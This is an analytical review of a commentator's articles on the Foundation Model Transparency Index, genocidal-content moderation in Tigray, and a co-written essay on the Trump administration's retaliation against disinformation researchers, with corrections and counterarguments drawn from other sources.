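Iyer often puts his own opinions inside a summary of someone else's research, usually near the beginning or the end, so readers can separate the two only by reading the study as well. Four pieces from 2023 to 2025 show what he thinks about technology companies and governments. Two cover how much AI developers disclose, one covers content moderation in Ethiopia, and one is an openly argued essay on the Trump administration and disinformation research.

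### Disclosure by AI developers

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which companies then adapt for many uses, from tutoring to fraud detection. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 10 developers of such models on 100 indicators of disclosure. A company earned one point for each indicator it satisfied with public information. The indicators cover three domains:

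- **Upstream** (32 indicators): what went into building the model, including data, human labor and computing power.
- **Model** (33 indicators): what the model is and can do, its risks, and the developer's safeguards.
- **Downstream** (35 indicators): how the developer distributes the model, what rules apply to users, and how the model affects society.

Iyer reported the results in *Looking Beyond the Black Box* on October 24, 2023. The average score was 37. Meta scored highest, with 54, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12. Amazon, Inflection and AI21 Labs scored zero on all the upstream indicators, and no company earned a point for disclosing who created its data or whether the data was under copyright.

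His figures are correct, but he credits the index to researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton. The paper and the researchers' announcement, AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), both list Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Iyer repeated the mistake in his second article seven months later.

He begins with a comparison to social media. In his view, the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data without their consent, show the harm that secrecy does. Bommasani and colleagues make the same comparison, with the same two examples, in the introduction to their paper. Because Iyer makes it before he mentions the paper, a reader would probably take it as his own argument.

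Iyer goes further than Bommasani and colleagues when he writes that companies must put transparency first to "prevent similar crises". They warn that organizations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government presses them to change. They also score developers on disclosure, whatever it reveals, so a developer that disclosed paying data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour and kept it private would not.

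Two other judgments appear to be his own. He writes that developers need to be more accountable for how they build their models and for the effects on society. He also says that the value of the research depends on whether tech companies, "which are not the best judges of the risks they create", respond to it. He doesn't argue for this view of the companies, though the findings give it some support. Many developers described what their models could do, but only two demonstrated any limitations, and none published an outside assessment of whether its safeguards worked. If he is right, relying on the index alone is a weak approach, because it leaves the response to companies that judge their own risks poorly.

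In his article of May 22, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Iyer (2024) summarizes the index's second edition and concludes that "smart regulation to require certain disclosures is necessary". He does not say which disclosures, or whether small developers should face the same rules as large ones. The index's researchers were more careful in 2023, when they said they did not mean to recommend broad disclosure requirements, which could do substantial harm if lawmakers ignored differences in developers' resources and business models. By the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) were encouraging policymakers to work out a minimum level of transparency and intervene where there had been little progress, a position close to Iyer's but less firm.

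Iyer calls the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 promising. He explains that the researchers had switched from searching for public information to asking companies to submit reports, but he does not discuss how this might have affected the average. Only companies willing to take part received a score, and Cohere and Inflection, both in the first edition, declined. Still, the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the change of companies explains little of the rise.

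This article also contains some slips. Iyer says the researchers examined 16 developers, but they scored 14. He also writes that some companies improved "while others deteriorated", although all eight repeat developers raised their scores, by between one point (OpenAI) and 50 points (AI21 Labs). His claim could be true only of their positions in the ranking.

### Whether transparency has improved

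The latest edition, from December 2025, reversed most of the gain.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public sources | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven developers, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 | 14 |

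IBM had the highest score in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

Part of the fall comes from a harder test. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to meet. They also added four companies, all of which scored poorly. But some developers did become more secretive. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but no longer does. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down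 from 74 percent.

The average is therefore four points higher than when Iyer first wrote about the index, but the test and the companies are different, so the rise is poor evidence of lasting improvement. The lack of better evidence helps his case for regulation. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, such as training data and how people use the models. By the time the 2025 edition came out, California and the European Union had passed laws requiring some transparency about the risks of the most advanced AI.

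### Objections to the index

Two days after Iyer's first article, the open-source research group EleutherAI published a long critique of the index. Its authors had a stake in the matter because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. They argued that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product, and that more than 10 of its questions made no sense for a free research model, because nobody can count the users of a model that anyone can download. OpenAI, meanwhile, received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" for GPT-4 after disclosing almost nothing about how it made the model.

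EleutherAI also predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game". Companies could hire staff to write documents for each indicator without changing anything important, and large firms could afford more of these staff than small ones. The same objection would apply to Iyer's position, because a law based on such a checklist could produce a lot of paperwork and little accountability.

According to EleutherAI, the researchers replied to some of this in correspondence. They said that a developer could earn points by stating that it did not store or sell user data, and that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, counted toward six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released the model's weights.

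The 2025 results support only part of the prediction. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so effort on paperwork does seem to raise scores. But the ranking did not follow company size. IBM, a large firm, came first, followed by two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, which placed ahead of Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Iyer does not mention the critique in his 2024 article.

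In a more recent objection, published in Tech Policy Press itself, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies and their critics are rushing into more disclosure without a strategy. Their article, *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, proposes settling first who needs the information and what decision it would help those people make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Iyer doesn't answer either question when he writes of "certain disclosures", although in 2023 he relayed the researchers' advice that policymakers should say where they want transparency and why.

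### Content moderation in Tigray

Iyer's distrust of companies' judgment also appears in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025), an article about the 2020 to 2022 war in that region of northern Ethiopia. It summarizes research led by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on how to recognize posts that incite genocide. Seven people, including journalists, activists and former content moderators, spent four months labeling posts about the war under rules based on X's policies. They disagreed on 71 percent of the posts at first and on 40 percent after discussion. The researchers also interviewed 15 former moderators, who said that in their jobs the majority view prevailed and their objections had little effect.

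The work is difficult because recognizing a threat can require knowledge of its context. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms failed to adequately moderate genocidal content during Tigray war* describes an Amharic post meaning "Clean the cockroaches" that some annotators did not flag, including one who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout. To recognize the threat, a reader had to know that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches.

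Iyer concludes that platforms need "a fundamental reorientation toward valuing contextual expertise", with more discussion among moderators and less deference to managers. He adds that platforms have failed to act on such concerns before. His position is mostly the researchers' own, and one of them, Nuredin Ali, makes a similar case for shared decisions in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026).

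The evidence for having annotators discuss posts is less conclusive than Iyer suggests. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, and he himself reports that one annotator sometimes persuaded the others. He also doesn't address how much time and labor discussion takes. The researchers limited the work to 55 posts a week to protect the annotators from distress. At that rate, each person would review fewer than 1,000 posts in four months, from a collection of 5.5 million. A platform could hire far more people, but it would still have to decide which posts deserve this much attention.

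Crisis Group, an organization that works to prevent wars, agrees that Meta should hire more moderators with better language skills, but argues that no algorithm or investment can fully solve the problem, because moderators cannot quickly check facts in a country whose governments have obstructed independent media. Another post in the study, which called a massacre in the city of Axum fake, supports this argument. The researchers could label the post a denial of violence because survivors, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had established that the killings happened. Iyer's recommendations are all for the platforms, and he does not discuss the Ethiopian government's part in the problem.

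The companies have said little in reply. X did not respond to the study, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. DAIR quotes an earlier statement from Facebook about its "longstanding work to protect people in Ethiopia".

### The essay on disinformation research

Nine days after the Tigray article, Iyer published his most openly political piece, *Fantasy Becomes Reality as Trump Takes Revenge on Disinformation Researchers*, with Dean Jackson, who had investigated social media platforms for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack. Jackson and Iyer (2025) argue that the Trump administration had turned a false story about censorship into government policy within 100 days. Because they wrote the piece together, it is impossible to tell which arguments came from Iyer.

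They write that by the end of April 2025, the attorney general had disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, and the agency that protects election systems had put 130 employees on leave. The State Department had closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation was canceling research grants. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) confirms that the foundation said it would not fund anti-misinformation work that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech.

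Jackson and Iyer's central claim is that the administration needs enemies to keep its supporters aggrieved, and that punishing those enemies "is itself a policy goal". On this view, researchers gain nothing by making concessions or renaming their field. In his 2022 brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Iyer also considered how rulers keep public support, but there his answer was that they promise safety and convenience.

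The essay proposes that researchers keep using the word "disinformation", look for allies and jobs in Europe, and answer hostile hearings with defiance, as some witnesses did before the House Un-American Activities Committee in the 1950s. The last proposal fits poorly with the essay's diagnosis, because a government that benefits from conflict may welcome a public fight. Europe may not be a safe refuge. A Dutch professor quoted in the essay warns that politicians elsewhere could copy the American campaign.

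Critics of the field believe that officials, academics and platforms used the fight against disinformation to suppress conservative speech. Type Investigations' *How Ideas of a Vast Censorship Network Moved From the Online Fringe* (2026) quotes Mike Benz, a former State Department official and one of the most prominent critics, who calls that fight "censorship in disguise". Jackson and Iyer dismiss the charge without examining it in detail. They write that the Supreme Court had rejected it, presumably referring to *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). There the Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

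Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that a similar public letter defending disinformation researchers gave no example of research that critics had misrepresented. This essay gives none either, and it documents the government's actions much better than the field's innocence. A Lawfare article answers the critics better. Its authors, one of whom had worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, point out that research centers published their findings on covert influence campaigns and that the observatory helped expose one run by the Pentagon. That is evidence against partisan bias in this part of the work, though it does not settle whether officials put improper pressure on platforms.

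The essay is also less careful than Iyer's summaries. Jackson and Iyer call a State Department official a "known white nationalist", but the evidence they give is that he took part in a conference for white nationalists. They also say the Federalist Society published an article by Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The article appeared in The Federalist, an unrelated magazine, as The Next Move's *America's Information War Self-Own* states.

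They predicted that retaliation would become more frequent and more severe. Orr Bueno (2026) reports in Byline Times that the administration has since used government power against individual researchers. This fits the prediction but does not prove the theory of motive, since officials who sincerely believed in a censorship network might do the same.

### AI alignment and catastrophic risk

Iyer does not appear to have stated a view on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. His 2023 article on the transparency index uses the phrase "AI safety" only to introduce an answer from Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, about what the project contributes to that field. His remark about companies and "the risks they create" comes in an article about labor, copyright, disclosure and social harm, and he does not extend it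 to catastrophic risk. Readers can't infer his opinion from the studies he chose to summarize, because a writer can cover a paper without sharing its authors' concerns.
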